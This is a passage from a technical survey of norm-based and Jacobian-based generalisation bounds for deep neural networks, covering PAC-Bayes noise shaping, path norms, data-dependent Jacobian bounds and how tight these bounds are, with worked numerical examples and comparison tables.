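Neyshabur and colleagues add the same amount of noise to every weight, although the output is far more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the amount of noise vary by direction and look for the best way to distribute it across directions.

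Their noise u has covariance σ²R, where R is a matrix they can choose, while the prior has covariance σ²I. They also choose a sensitivity matrix A such that, at every allowed input, no output changes by more than ‖Au‖. The average of ‖Au‖² is σ² Tr(ARAᵀ), and with probability at least 1/2 the actual value is at most about four times that. Requiring ‖Au‖ to stay below γ/4 fixes σ. The divergence KL is then at most half of

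c · Tr(ARAᵀ) + Tr(R) − ln det(R) − (number of weights),

where c is about 65 times the sum of squared weights divided by γ². Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the best shape,

R = (I + cAᵀA)⁻¹.

If A is the weight Jacobian, AᵀA is the gradient outer product over weights. The best noise is therefore small in the directions where AᵀA has large eigenvalues and as wide as the prior in the directions that don't affect the output. There, only the trained weights' distance from zero adds to the divergence. Suppose (1, 1) were the only input to the two-unit network. The weight gradient there has a squared length of 9, the squared weights add up to 7, and a margin of 2 makes c about 113. The best noise then has about a thousandth of the prior's variance along the gradient and the same variance as the prior in the five perpendicular directions.

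In their theorems, Yi and colleagues bound each layer's Jacobian by b times the product of the other layers' spectral norms. Their gain depends on the structure they assume for A. Let Φ be the squared product of the layers' spectral norms, multiplied by Σ ‖W_l‖²/s(W_l)². The table shows the factor that multiplies b²/(γ²n) under the square root.

| Noise | Factor | With L = 10, h = 100 and 10 classes |
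|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, equal in all directions | L² h ln(Lh) Φ | 69,000 Φ |
| Yi and colleagues, A diagonal | L² h² Φ | 1,000,000 Φ |
| Yi and colleagues, A of low rank | L² K Φ, for K classes | 1,000 Φ |

The diagonal choice removes a logarithm but gives a looser bound for wide networks. The low-rank choice improves the bound by replacing the width with the number of classes K, because each layer's weight Jacobian has only K rows. After taking square roots, the bound in this example falls by a factor of about 8.

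That result is less secure than the classical ones. The proof approximates the change in the output to first order and drops the remainder, although the noise is not infinitesimal. It also builds A from the singular vectors of the Jacobian at one input x, but the margin condition has to hold at all inputs. In the two-unit network, the weight gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1) at one input and (1, −1, 0, 0, 2, 0) at the other, so noise perpendicular to the first gradient can still change the output at the second input. A subspace that covers every input could need many more than K dimensions.

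The framework also covers convolutional and residual layers. In a convolutional layer, the squared length of the shared filter replaces the squared Frobenius norm of the full matrix, so a filter that slides over 1,000 positions counts once instead of 1,000 times. One of the two convolutional proofs treats the ReLU as if it acted on each frequency of the signal separately, which is only an approximation. In a residual layer, s(W) + 1 replaces s(W). Yi and colleagues interpret this as a reason why skip connections prevent exponential growth with depth, but the formula supports that only if the layer norms are small. If s(W) = 1 in each of ten layers, the product of the s(W) + 1 factors is already 2^10 = 1,024.

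*Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) and *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) have since extended the framework to graph neural networks, the second for inputs that an adversary may alter. According to the first paper, an analysis that treats each layer's noise separately, as the theorems do, misses part of how sensitivity is linked across layers, and the bounds may not be tight enough.

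### Path norms

Multiplying a whole layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves a norm product unchanged, but rescaling a single hidden unit changes it. In the two-unit network, multiplying only the first row of W by 10 and dividing only the first entry of v by 10 raises the spectral product from 2.83 to 20.1.

Path norms avoid this problem. A path runs from one input coordinate through one unit in each layer to an output. The L¹ path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path and sums these products over all paths. The two-unit network has two paths without a zero weight, with products 2 · 1 and 1 · 1, so its path norm is 3. After the rescaling, the first product is 20 · 0.1, still 2.

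*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses path products to bound how far a network's output moves when its weights change. The bound is sharper than earlier ones and also applies to networks with skip connections, such as ResNets. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) derives a generalisation bound from the L¹ path norm and evaluates it on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, where the bound is about 30 orders of magnitude too large. Like layer norms, path norms ignore cancellation between units. For example, relu(x₁) − relu(x₁) is zero everywhere, but its path norm and spectral product are both 2.

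## Generalisation bounds that use Jacobians measured on data

A product of spectral norms bounds a network's sensitivity at every input, including inputs that never occur. The Jacobian norm at the training examples is usually much smaller than this product. But a generalisation bound concerns new data, so a proof that uses Jacobians measured on the training examples also needs an argument or assumption about the Jacobian at unseen inputs.

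### From the input Jacobian to a distance

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, turn the margin of a training example into a distance in input space. Let r be the distance from a training input x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. On the straight line between the two, the output changes by at most r times the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian along the way. The difference between two class scores changes by at most √2 times as much. Since the margin has to fall to zero,

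r ≥ margin / (√2 · largest s(J) within distance r of x).

The paper puts the √2 in the numerator, which doubles the guaranteed distance, but this affects only a constant.

Larger but simpler measures of sensitivity can replace the local Jacobian, but the guaranteed distance is then shorter. Suppose the two-unit network assigns an input to one class if its output is positive and to the other if it is zero. With a single output, the factor of √2 is not needed, and the guarantees are as follows.

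| Sensitivity in the denominator | Distance at (1, 1) | Distance at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm within distance r | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Largest Jacobian norm anywhere | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| Spectral product | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Frobenius product | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Actual distance | 1.41 | 1.00 |

### Covering the inputs

Sokolić and colleagues get from these distances to the generalisation gap with an argument by Xu and Mannor. Suppose the network classifies every training example correctly, and each one is more than r away from any input with a different prediction. Divide the input space into cells of diameter at most r, and count each cell once per class. If a new example shares its cell and its label with a training example, the network classifies it correctly too. Errors can only occur in cells without a training example, and these become rare when n is much larger than the number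 of cells K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The bound depends explicitly on the dimension of the data, but not on the network's depth or width. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, each class needs up to (2C/r)ᵏ cells, where C depends on the surface's size and shape. With ten classes, C = r and 50,000 examples, the first term alone gives a bound of 0.53 for k = 10 and 17 for k = 20. Halving the Jacobian doubles r and divides the number of cells by 2ᵏ, so the bound depends much more strongly on sensitivity than a norm-product bound does.

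The theorem uses the largest Jacobian norm in a neighbourhood of each training point, which is hard to compute, so Sokolić and colleagues measured the norm only at the points themselves. They trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST digits, with weight normalisation, which fixes the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. With this normalisation, the Frobenius product grows with width and depth, yet the deeper and wider networks were more accurate on test data. The largest Jacobian norm on the training set fell as depth and width increased, which fits the theory.

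On the test set, however, the largest Jacobian norm rose with depth. The outputs in this experiment were softmax probabilities, which level off at confidently classified training points but must change steeply somewhere before the prediction switches. The maximum in the theorem also covers the inputs where this steep change happens, so the largest norm on the training set is a poor substitute for it.

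They also penalised the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian during training. For ImageNet they instead penalised the squared gradient of one randomly chosen output with respect to each layer's input, which takes less compute. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on images reduced to 128 × 128 pixels.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.82% | 28.29% | 61.53 |
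| No augmentation, with penalty | 59.52% | 35.69% | 23.83 |
| Augmentation | 59.89% | 46.75% | 13.14 |
| Augmentation, with penalty | 59.54% | 47.51% | 12.03 |

Without augmentation, the penalty cut the gap by 38 points, but 30 of those came from lower training accuracy. With augmentation, there was little room for improvement. The penalty helped most when data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, it raised a residual network's test accuracy from 55.69% to 62.79% with 2,500 training images, and from 93.34% to 94.32% with all 50,000 and augmentation. The full penalty made training on MNIST ten times slower, while the version that needs less computation increased training time on ImageNet by 58%.

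MacDonald and colleagues use a similar covering argument to bound a regression error. Let f* be the true function, and suppose that f matches it exactly on the training data. If every possible input has a training example within distance t, then neither function can change much over that distance, and

average of ‖f(x) − f*(x)‖ ≤ t · (Lipschitz constant of f* + maxᵢ (s(J(xᵢ)) + Vᵢ)),

where Vᵢ is the largest change in the Jacobian within distance t of training point i. This variation term covers the step from measured to unseen inputs. The theorem assumes labels without noise and a data distribution that random samples fill evenly enough, which MacDonald and colleagues prove for uniform distributions on many curved surfaces.

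The distance t shrinks slowly in high dimensions, roughly as (ln n/n)^(1/k). For 50,000 inputs spread uniformly over a unit cube and a failure probability of 1%, their formula gives t = 0.04 in two dimensions. In ten dimensions it gives t = 1.6, half the diagonal of the cube, and halving t would take more than a thousand times as much data. MacDonald and colleagues did not compute the bound for any network. They explain that doing so would require the variation terms and an estimate of the Lipschitz constant of a generative network that had produced the data.

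### Geometric complexity and the Poincaré inequality

Covering the input space makes the bound so large because it allows for every function with a given sensitivity. In *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023) try to avoid this by using an average over the data. As in their later work on neural collapse, they assume that the input distribution satisfies the Poincaré inequality, which means that a function's variance is at most c times its mean squared gradient.

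This holds for Gaussian distributions, many mixtures of Gaussians and uniform distributions on well-behaved regions. It fails if the data fall into separate pieces, because a function can then have zero gradient everywhere in the data and still take different values on different pieces. Munn and colleagues argue that one image can usually be morphed smoothly into another, but they give no value of c for real images.

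Their theorem limits the error on new data, with probability at least 1 − δ, to the share of training points with margin γ or less, plus

36√(kπ) · (m + √(c · GC/δ)) / (γn) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here k is the number of classes, GC is a limit on the geometric complexity over the whole distribution, and m is a limit on the length of the average output. Both limits are fixed in advance. Dividing by γ gives a margin-normalised measure that does not involve layers or weight norms.

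The theorem cannot be true as stated. Suppose two classes have labels +1 and −1, and a function is zero except for a narrow bump around each of the n training points, where it peaks at that point's label. A ReLU network can represent such a function. If a bump has radius r and height 1, its slope is about 1/r on a region whose volume is proportional to rᵈ in d dimensions. The geometric complexity is then proportional to n · rᵈ⁻², which goes to zero with r when d is at least 3.

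These bumps fit any labels, even random ones, with a margin of 1. On almost all new data the output is zero, which the two-class version of the theorem counts as an error. Yet with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, that version would guarantee an error of at most about 2%. The proof fails because it covers only the interval containing a single output, while the n training outputs form a vector with n entries, which needs a far larger cover.

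Another obstacle to using the formula is that its geometric complexity is an average over the unknown distribution, whereas experimenters measure the average over the training set. For a fixed function with one output and Lipschitz constant L, Munn and colleagues show that the two averages differ by little more than a term of order L²/√n (they write L, but their proof gives L²). However, a trained network is not fixed in advance, so this result does not cover it. The bumps show how much this matters, because a smooth bump has zero slope at its peak, where the training point lies, and so the training-set average is zero.

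Munn and colleagues' experiments do not depend on the theorem. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with true and with random labels, and tracked the gap between training and test accuracy. Geometric complexity rose with the gap in all four cases. Dividing it by the margin removed its growth over training, as it did for the spectral product in Bartlett and colleagues' AlexNet experiment. Munn and colleagues did not evaluate the bound, so their results support margin-normalised geometric complexity as an indicator of the gap but give no guarantee about the gap's size.

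### Input gradients in a PAC-Bayes bound

Gat, Adi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Gradient Norm in PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, start from a general bound with a free parameter λ. The average test loss of networks drawn from Q exceeds their average training loss by at most

(C + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

C measures how much the losses of networks drawn from the prior P vary between training sets. Most earlier work controls it by assuming that the loss never exceeds some limit. Gat and colleagues use a log-Sobolev inequality instead, a stronger relative of the Poincaré inequality, and obtain

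C ≤ ln E exp(λ²σ² · e^ℓ(w) · g(w) / (2n)), averaged over weights w drawn from P.

Here ℓ(w) is the expected loss of the network with weights w, and g(w) is the expected squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. The inputs of each class must follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and a certain exponential average of the loss must be equal for all classes, whatever the weights.

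The gradient in this bound is that of the loss with respect to the input, not that of the network's output, and it is computed for random networks drawn from the prior. The trained network affects only the training loss and the KL divergence, so training that makes the function smoother does not reduce C.

Gat and colleagues checked whether the loss was balanced across classes on ten image architectures. They found a mean loss of 4.605, with a standard deviation across classes of at most 0.022. That mean is ln 100, the loss of a uniform guess among 100 classes, so the networks they checked seem to have been untrained, which is appropriate for a condition on the prior. They also found smaller gradients in deeper networks and attributed this to vanishing gradients, which also make a network hard to train.

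With λ = n and a prior variance of 0.01, the reported bound is 0.04 for a three-layer network on MNIST, compared with 0.41 from the method of Dziugaite and Roy. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the reported bound is 0.05, compared with 4.81 from a bound that assumes the loss is bounded.

These values are doubtful because the average over w in the formula is infinite for a Gaussian prior and the cross-entropy loss. The loss grows at least in proportion to the size of the weights, so the expression inside the average grows as the exponential of an exponential, and the Gaussian density falls too slowly to compensate. An estimate from a limited number of draws misses the rare large weights and comes out finite.

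### Replacing part of a norm product

The classical proofs bound the growth of an error in layer l by the product of the spectral norms of all later layers. At an input x, a small error grows by a factor of at most s(K(x)), where K(x) is the Jacobian of the output with respect to layer l. A measured Jacobian norm can therefore replace the product of the later layers' norms, and the measured length of a hidden vector can replace the product of the earlier layers' norms. Three lines of work make these replacements, and they handle unseen data in different ways.

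In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) prove a generalisation bound for a compressed version of the trained network rather than for the original. They inject noise into one layer of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and observe that it fades as it passes through the layers above. A network with this property should tolerate small random errors in its weights, so its weights can be described less precisely.

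To measure this stability, they define the cushion of a layer with weight matrix W as the smallest value of

‖Wq‖ / (‖W‖ · ‖q‖)

over the training set, where q is the layer's input and ‖W‖ the Frobenius norm. A large cushion means that the layer passes on its actual inputs better than random noise. In the two-unit network, the cushion of W is √5/(√5 · √2) = 0.71. The interlayer cushion is the corresponding ratio for the Jacobian from one layer to a later one, and μ→ denotes its smallest value over all later layers and the layer itself.

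The compression replaces W by an average of random sign matrices, each multiplied by its inner product with W. Because the sign matrices are fixed in advance, it takes only one number per sign matrix to describe the layer. The error behaves like random noise, so layers with large cushions need fewer numbers. Counting the possible compressed networks gives a complexity term of order

√( (c²L² · max ‖f(x)‖² / (γ²n)) · Σ 1/(μₗ² μₗ→²) ),

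up to logarithmic factors. Here L is the number of layers, μₗ the cushion of layer l, and c the largest factor by which the ReLUs shorten a hidden vector. All of these come from the training data. The proof also assumes that the network responds almost linearly to the compression noise on those data.

The compressed network only has to approximate the original on the training set, so the proof doesn't need to show that the original's cushions stay large on other inputs. But the guarantee then covers only the compressed network, and the original could behave differently on new data. Width also remains in the bound, because μ→ includes the ratio for a layer and itself, which is 1/√h for h units. Even with ideal cushions, the complexity term is at least of order √(L³h/n).

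*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives a guarantee for the original network. The PAC-Bayes proof for norm products needs weight noise to leave the outputs nearly unchanged on new inputs as well as on training inputs. The norm product ensures this for every input, but measured Jacobians do so only for the inputs at which they were measured.

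Nagarajan and Kolter use a PAC-Bayes argument to show that properties measured on the training data, such as bounds on the length of a hidden vector or the norm of an interlayer Jacobian, also hold for most new inputs. Each property must hold on the training data with a margin, and weight noise must rarely break it. Whether noise breaks a property in one layer depends on properties of the earlier layers, so the proof takes the layers in order from the input and adds a small probability of failure at each step.

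The resulting bound contains no product of spectral norms, but it does contain the inverse of the smallest absolute pre-activation (the input to a ReLU) over all units and training examples. The proof needs this term because noise that switches a ReLU on or off changes the Jacobian abruptly. In the two-unit network, the smallest absolute pre-activation is 1. A layer with 1,000 units has 50 million pre-activations over 50,000 examples, and if their absolute values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would typically be about 0.00000002. The assumption that pre-activations stay away from zero is therefore a serious restriction, even though it concerns only the training data.

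**Lipschitz augmentation.** Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, build the measured conditions into the loss. They choose limits for the hidden vectors' lengths and for the Jacobians between all pairs of layers. For each condition they define a factor that is 1 while the quantity is below its limit and falls continuously to 0 above it. The augmented loss is

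1 − (1 − ordinary loss) · (product of all the factors).

The augmented loss equals the ordinary loss when every condition holds, and is 1, the same as for a wrong answer, when any condition fails badly. It is never smaller than the ordinary loss, so an upper bound on it also bounds the error. This bound already accounts for the probability that a new input has a large Jacobian.

The augmented loss is constant wherever the network is too sensitive, so it also changes gently with each layer's output. This lets Wei and Ma cover the layers one by one, as Bartlett and colleagues do, but with the measured limits in place of partial spectral products. The cover must also include the factors, so the Jacobian itself must change smoothly. The theorem therefore requires smooth nonlinearities and does not apply directly to ReLUs. If the measured quantities stay small, the bound grows polynomially with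 depth, whereas norm products can grow exponentially. In Wei and Ma's experiments, penalising the Jacobians improved test performance.

### The all-layer margin

In *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Neural Networks and Robust Classification*, Wei and Ma later found a simpler way to combine these measurements, called the all-layer margin. While the usual margin depends only on the final scores, the all-layer margin is the size of the smallest set of perturbations, applied to all layers together, that makes the network misclassify an example. A perturbation δₗ of layer l adds δₗ times the norm of the layer's input to the layer's output, and the size of the set is √(Σ‖δₗ‖²).

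For small perturbations and a single output, the all-layer margin has a direct link to the weight gradient. Let q be the input to layer l and u the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's result. The perturbation changes the output by ‖q‖ times the inner product of u and δₗ. But ‖q‖·‖u‖ is also the length of the gradient with respect to that layer's weights. The cheapest way to bring an output f(x) to zero therefore costs approximately

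|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where the gradient covers all the weights. In the two-unit network, this gives 3/√9 = 1 at (1, 1) and 2/√6 = 0.82 at (1, −1).

For a network that classifies all training examples correctly, the generalisation bound limits the error on new data. It uses the average of 1/(all-layer margin)² over the training set, which to first order is the weight trace with each example's squared gradient divided by its squared output. The average is 1.25 for the two-unit network. The bound multiplies the square root of this average by a complexity for each layer, based on the layer's weight norm, and divides by √n, up to logarithmic factors.

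The weight trace therefore appears in this generalisation bound, but only together with the margin and the layer norms, both of which are necessary. Rescaling the two-unit network by 10 leaves its function unchanged but reduces the all-layer margin at (1, 1) to about 0.13. Since the bound applies to every network in the class, one can choose the scaling that gives the smallest bound.

The proof has to connect margins measured on training data to new data. It relies on the all-layer margin changing only slightly when a layer changes slightly, so a cover of each layer is enough to cover the margin. Wei and Ma use measured Jacobians only after this step, together with hidden-vector lengths, to bound the all-layer margin from below. They also trained networks to have larger all-layer margins, which improved accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial test inputs.

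### Effective dimension of the features

A Jacobian norm measures how strongly a layer's weights affect the output, but it does not count how many weight directions matter. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, do that with the spectra of the hidden vectors. Let Fₗ be the matrix whose columns are the vectors leaving layer l for all n training examples, and let layer l have dₗ units. Their bound on the generalisation gap is of order

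√( (1/n) Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) · d_eff(Fₗ₋₁Fₗ₋₁ᵀ) ),

where d_eff is a smoothed rank that counts the directions the vectors actually occupy. It does the same job as the soft rank of the Fisher matrix.

The weight gradient explains the formula. For a layer it is uqᵀ, so a change in the weights has an effect only if it acts on directions that the inputs q occupy. If there are r such directions, each of the dₗ units has r relevant weights, which gives dₗ · r. The inputs have dₗ₋₁ coordinates, so specifying the r-dimensional subspace that these directions span takes up to about dₗ₋₁ · r more numbers.

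For ten layers of width 100 and 50,000 examples, the formula gives a vacuous bound of 2 if every direction is in use, and about 0.45 if each layer has an effective dimension of 5. Both values omit constants and logarithms.

The proof gives each trained function its own complexity, called the pointwise dimension. This is ln(1/p), where p is the probability, under a fixed prior over functions, of all functions within distance ε of the trained one. If p is one in a million, the complexity is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The complexity equals the PAC-Bayes divergence when Q is the prior restricted to functions within ε of the trained one.

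Unseen data cause the same difficulty here, because the distance between two functions depends on their losses on the whole distribution as well as on the training set. Li and Xu prove one theorem without extra conditions, but its spectra include features of unseen data. A second theorem uses only the observed features, but assumes that, at a given resolution, they occupy essentially the same subspaces as features of the whole distribution. Li and Xu call proving this assumption from properties of the features a substantive open problem, and suggest that splitting the sample might avoid the problem.

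The paper's experiments support the idea behind the measure. Complexity decreased as networks grew larger, training reduced the effective rank of the features, and stochastic gradient descent with momentum tended to find low-complexity solutions. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers ended with an effective rank near zero. However, the theorems cover only fully connected networks.

### Jacobians along the training path

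Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, track the weight Jacobian J throughout training. Each row of J is the gradient of one training output with respect to the weights. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to those outputs. If training follows the loss gradient continuously, the weights move in the direction −Jᵀg. If Jᵀv = 0 throughout training for some output direction v, an error in that direction never moves the weights, so it cannot affect a prediction on new data.

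Suppose the training set contains the same picture twice, once with the label +1 and once with −1. The network's outputs for the two copies are always equal and have the same gradient, so Jᵀ(1, −1) = 0. The disagreement between the labels stays in the training error and does not harm predictions on other inputs. Litman and Guo call the space of directions that Jᵀ maps to zero the reservoir. In practice, it also approximately includes directions in which the neural tangent kernel JJᵀ has very small eigenvalues.

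For squared loss, the movement of the test outputs is provably an exact linear function of the movement of the training outputs, even if the kernel changes a lot. In one experiment, the change in the kernel reached 4.8 times the kernel's initial size, and the linear map still reproduced the test movement with a correlation of 0.991. The theorem assumes nothing about the labels, so it also holds for networks that fit random labels and can't bound the generalisation gap by itself.

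A further bound assumes that the network is smooth and that the training inputs are dense. It limits the part of the test movement that the training outputs leave undetermined to a constant times

h^(m − k/2),

where h describes how far new inputs can be from the nearest training input, k is the dimension of the data and m is the number of derivatives that the theorem requires. The analysis uses a pathwise Jacobian-Sobolev norm. A Sobolev norm measures a function together with its derivatives, so this one concerns how smoothly the weight Jacobian varies with the input over the course of training.

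Greater smoothness reduces the amount of data needed in high dimensions. If h shrinks as n^(−1/k), then for k = 10 and m = 6 the bound falls only as n^(−0.1), and halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. With m = 10 it falls as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as much data. A ReLU network doesn't have the derivatives this bound requires.

Litman and Guo also write the expected generalisation gap as an average of self-influences. An example's self-influence is how much its presence in the training set changed the network's loss on that example. This is also related to the weight trace, because in one step of gradient descent with learning rate η on the loss ½(f − y)², an example changes its own output by η/n times its residual times its squared weight gradient. The self-influence adds up these effects over training, including how later steps amplify or undo them.

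The pathwise norm combines derivatives with respect to weights and inputs, but it does not give a bound in terms of the two traces. No bound that contains both traces seems to be well known. Ma and Ying come close by combining their first-layer inequality with a covering argument, but their final bound replaces the traces with the learning rate and other training settings. MacDonald and colleagues say that this bound improves with the number of examples even more slowly than their own.

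## How tight the bounds are

A bound based on the norm product can be too large for two reasons. The product may overestimate how sensitive the network is, and the theorem has to hold for every network with that product, including ones that training would never produce.

### The norm product and the actual sensitivity

The two-unit network has a spectral product of 2.83 and a Lipschitz constant of 2.24, so the product overestimates the constant by a factor of 1.26. If each of 20 layers multiplied the overestimate by the same factor, the product would be about 100 times too large. The classical bounds are proportional to the product divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples, so offsetting a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many examples.

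The excess comes from misalignment between layers, which is easiest to see for linear layers of rank one. Such a layer responds to a single input direction a and sends everything to a single output direction c. If both vectors have length 1, its matrix is s·caᵀ, where s is its spectral norm. For L such layers in a row, the spectral norm of the whole map is exactly

(product of all s) · |a₂·c₁| · |a₃·c₂| · … · |a_L·c_{L−1}|.

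The norm product leaves out the inner products, which are at most 1. In a layer of 1,000 units, two unrelated directions typically have an inner product of about 0.03. The norm product overestimates less when layers have higher rank, because they also stretch vectors that don't line up with their strongest direction.

Training aligns the layers to some extent. In the balanced linear networks that Tansley and colleagues studied, each layer's strongest output direction is the next layer's strongest input direction, so the product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant. ReLUs disturb this alignment because they set different units to zero for different inputs. If a vector is spread evenly over the units and a ReLU sets half of them to zero, the vector's length falls by a factor of √2, or by a factor of about 1,000 if this happens at each of 20 layers.

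In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2024) compared the norm product of trained networks with the largest Jacobian norm they could find, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Searching beyond the training data raised this lower bound very little, so the true constant is probably close to it. The norm product was much larger, especially in deep networks.

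*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* notes that the product of the weight matrices' norms up to a given layer is usually large compared with the measured length of the hidden vectors at that layer. Using the measured lengths instead often makes the bound substantially smaller.

### Lower bounds for the whole class

Bartlett and colleagues showed that the Rademacher complexity of the class of ReLU networks with a spectral product of at most r is at least a constant times r‖X‖/n, where ‖X‖ is again the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. Any upper bound on the complexity of the whole class must therefore grow at least linearly with r.

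The class of ReLU networks with a spectral product of at most r includes every linear function with a weight vector of length up to r/2. Two hidden units with weight vectors w and −w and output weights 1 and −1 compute relu(w·x) − relu(−w·x) = w·x, and any further layers can pass the two hidden values on unchanged. The spectral product of this network is 2‖w‖. For inputs of length b, these linear functions alone have a Rademacher complexity of at least 0.35·rb/√n.

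Golowich and colleagues proved a stronger result for a suitably chosen loss and set of inputs. If only the spectral norms are limited, the complexity also grows as the square root of the width, so a bound that depends only on spectral norms cannot be independent of width. This extra factor disappears if the Frobenius norms are limited.

Nong and Ledent object that such lower bounds reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class. For example, the functions ax on positive numbers, with a between 0 and r, have Rademacher complexity proportional to r, but those with a above zero all give positive outputs and so are the same classifier. The lower bounds also don't cover bounded losses, such as the ramp loss. For those losses, parameter-counting bounds depend on the norms only through logarithms. They therefore replace the norm product with the number of weights, even for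 the whole class.

The lower bounds also do not apply to smaller classes of networks, because they rely on networks that are about as sensitive as their norm product allows. A trained network whose Jacobians on the data are far smaller than its norm product belongs to one of these smaller classes, which may have much lower complexity. Bounds that use measured Jacobians are meant to exploit this.

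### Computed values for real networks

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) computes a recent norm-based bound for two ordinary trained networks. For a small convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.50%, the bound on the error was about 3 × 10⁸%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%, it was about 4 × 10²¹%. If the norms stayed fixed and the bound fell as 1/√n, reducing it to 100% would take about 10¹³ times as much data for the first network and 10³⁹ times as much for the second.

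That bound comes from *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues, 2023). It is designed to exploit convolutional layers, in which each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. In the ordinary peeling bound, a filter that slides over 32 × 32 positions appears 1,024 times in the layer's weight matrix, so the matrix's Frobenius norm is 32 times the filter's. The newer bound instead uses the filter's norm multiplied by the square root of the number of positions in a patch, a factor of 3 for a 3 × 3 filter. Over five layers, this reduces the extra factor from about 34 million to 243, though it still grows exponentially with depth.

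The bounds of Galanti and colleagues are very far from non-vacuous on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, describe them as approaching non-vacuity for convolutional networks. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the large values to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the weight norms during training. It is unclear how much of the excess this explains, but results for networks trained to have small norms don't carry over to ordinary ones.

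Published plots can also make norm-based bounds look tighter than they are. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in its experiments and notes that this is standard in the literature. Many of the original papers never calculated the constants. Such plots can show which bound grows faster with width, but not whether any bound on the error is below 100%.

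### Low rank and sparse weights

Trained weight matrices often have approximately low rank or many weights near zero. The classical bounds benefit from this only indirectly, through the norms.

Pinto and colleagues explain why peeling cannot detect rank when it limits only the spectral norm. Each step looks for the matrix that makes a single summed vector as long as possible. A matrix of rank one can do this as well as any other, so restricting the class to rank one leaves the result unchanged. They instead give every output coordinate its own random numbers, which lets matrices of higher rank score higher. They then use a chain rule in which the rank enters through the spread of the possible hidden vectors. This spread depends on the smallest rank among the layers so far, so ranks no longer multiply across layers. For L layers of width h and rank at most r, inputs of length b and spectral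 norms of 1, their complexity bound is of order

Cᴸ · b · L · r · √(h/n).

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* estimates that the constant C is at least 11, which would add a factor of 26 billion to the bound for a ten-layer network. Pinto and colleagues believe that this factor is an artefact of the proof and that a better proof could remove it.

The rank-sparse paper's own bound avoids this constant. Its proof separates large singular values from small ones, as Nong and Ledent do with individual weights. The few large ones form a low-rank matrix, whose parameters the proof counts, and the many small ones form a matrix with a small norm.

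The next table compares the bounds for a network with ten layers of width 100, b/γ = 1, and every non-zero singular value equal to 1. As before, each number is the bound multiplied by √n, without constants or logarithms. The two newest bounds are in their pure counting form. With 50,000 examples, anything above 224 is vacuous.

| Bound | Dense layers of rank 3 | Diagonal layers of full rank |
|---|---|---|
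| Peeling | 768 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Covering and PAC-Bayes | 548 | 3,162 |
| Pinto and colleagues, with C = 1 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Rank-sparse | 245 | 1,414 |
| Nong and Ledent | 1,000 | 100 |
| Parameter count | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each of the two newest bounds does best on the structure it was designed for, and is no better than counting all the parameters on the other structure. Only the sparse bound, when applied to diagonal layers, is below 224, and including the missing constants could raise it above that.

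The experiments also favoured the structures that the bounds rely on. For MNIST, the rank-sparse paper placed four linear layers before each nonlinear one and used the strongest weight decay that still gave 90% accuracy, both of which encourage low rank. As the hidden layers grew from 300 to 700 units, accuracy stayed about the same and the rank-sparse bound grew more slowly than competing bounds. Nong and Ledent trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Their bound and the rank-sparse bound were both much smaller than a parameter count.

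Both bounds have an adjustable setting p that balances counting parameters against using norms. In the rank-sparse paper, p = 0, which means pure counting, was often best for convolutional layers. In Nong and Ledent's experiments, the best p rose when measured hidden-vector lengths replaced the norms of the earlier layers. Norms were therefore more useful when the bound didn't depend on their full worst-case product.

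Both papers state that their bounds remain vacuous for large networks. Nong and Ledent regard this as a limitation of all uniform-convergence bounds that don't use a prior fitted to data.

### The limits of uniform convergence

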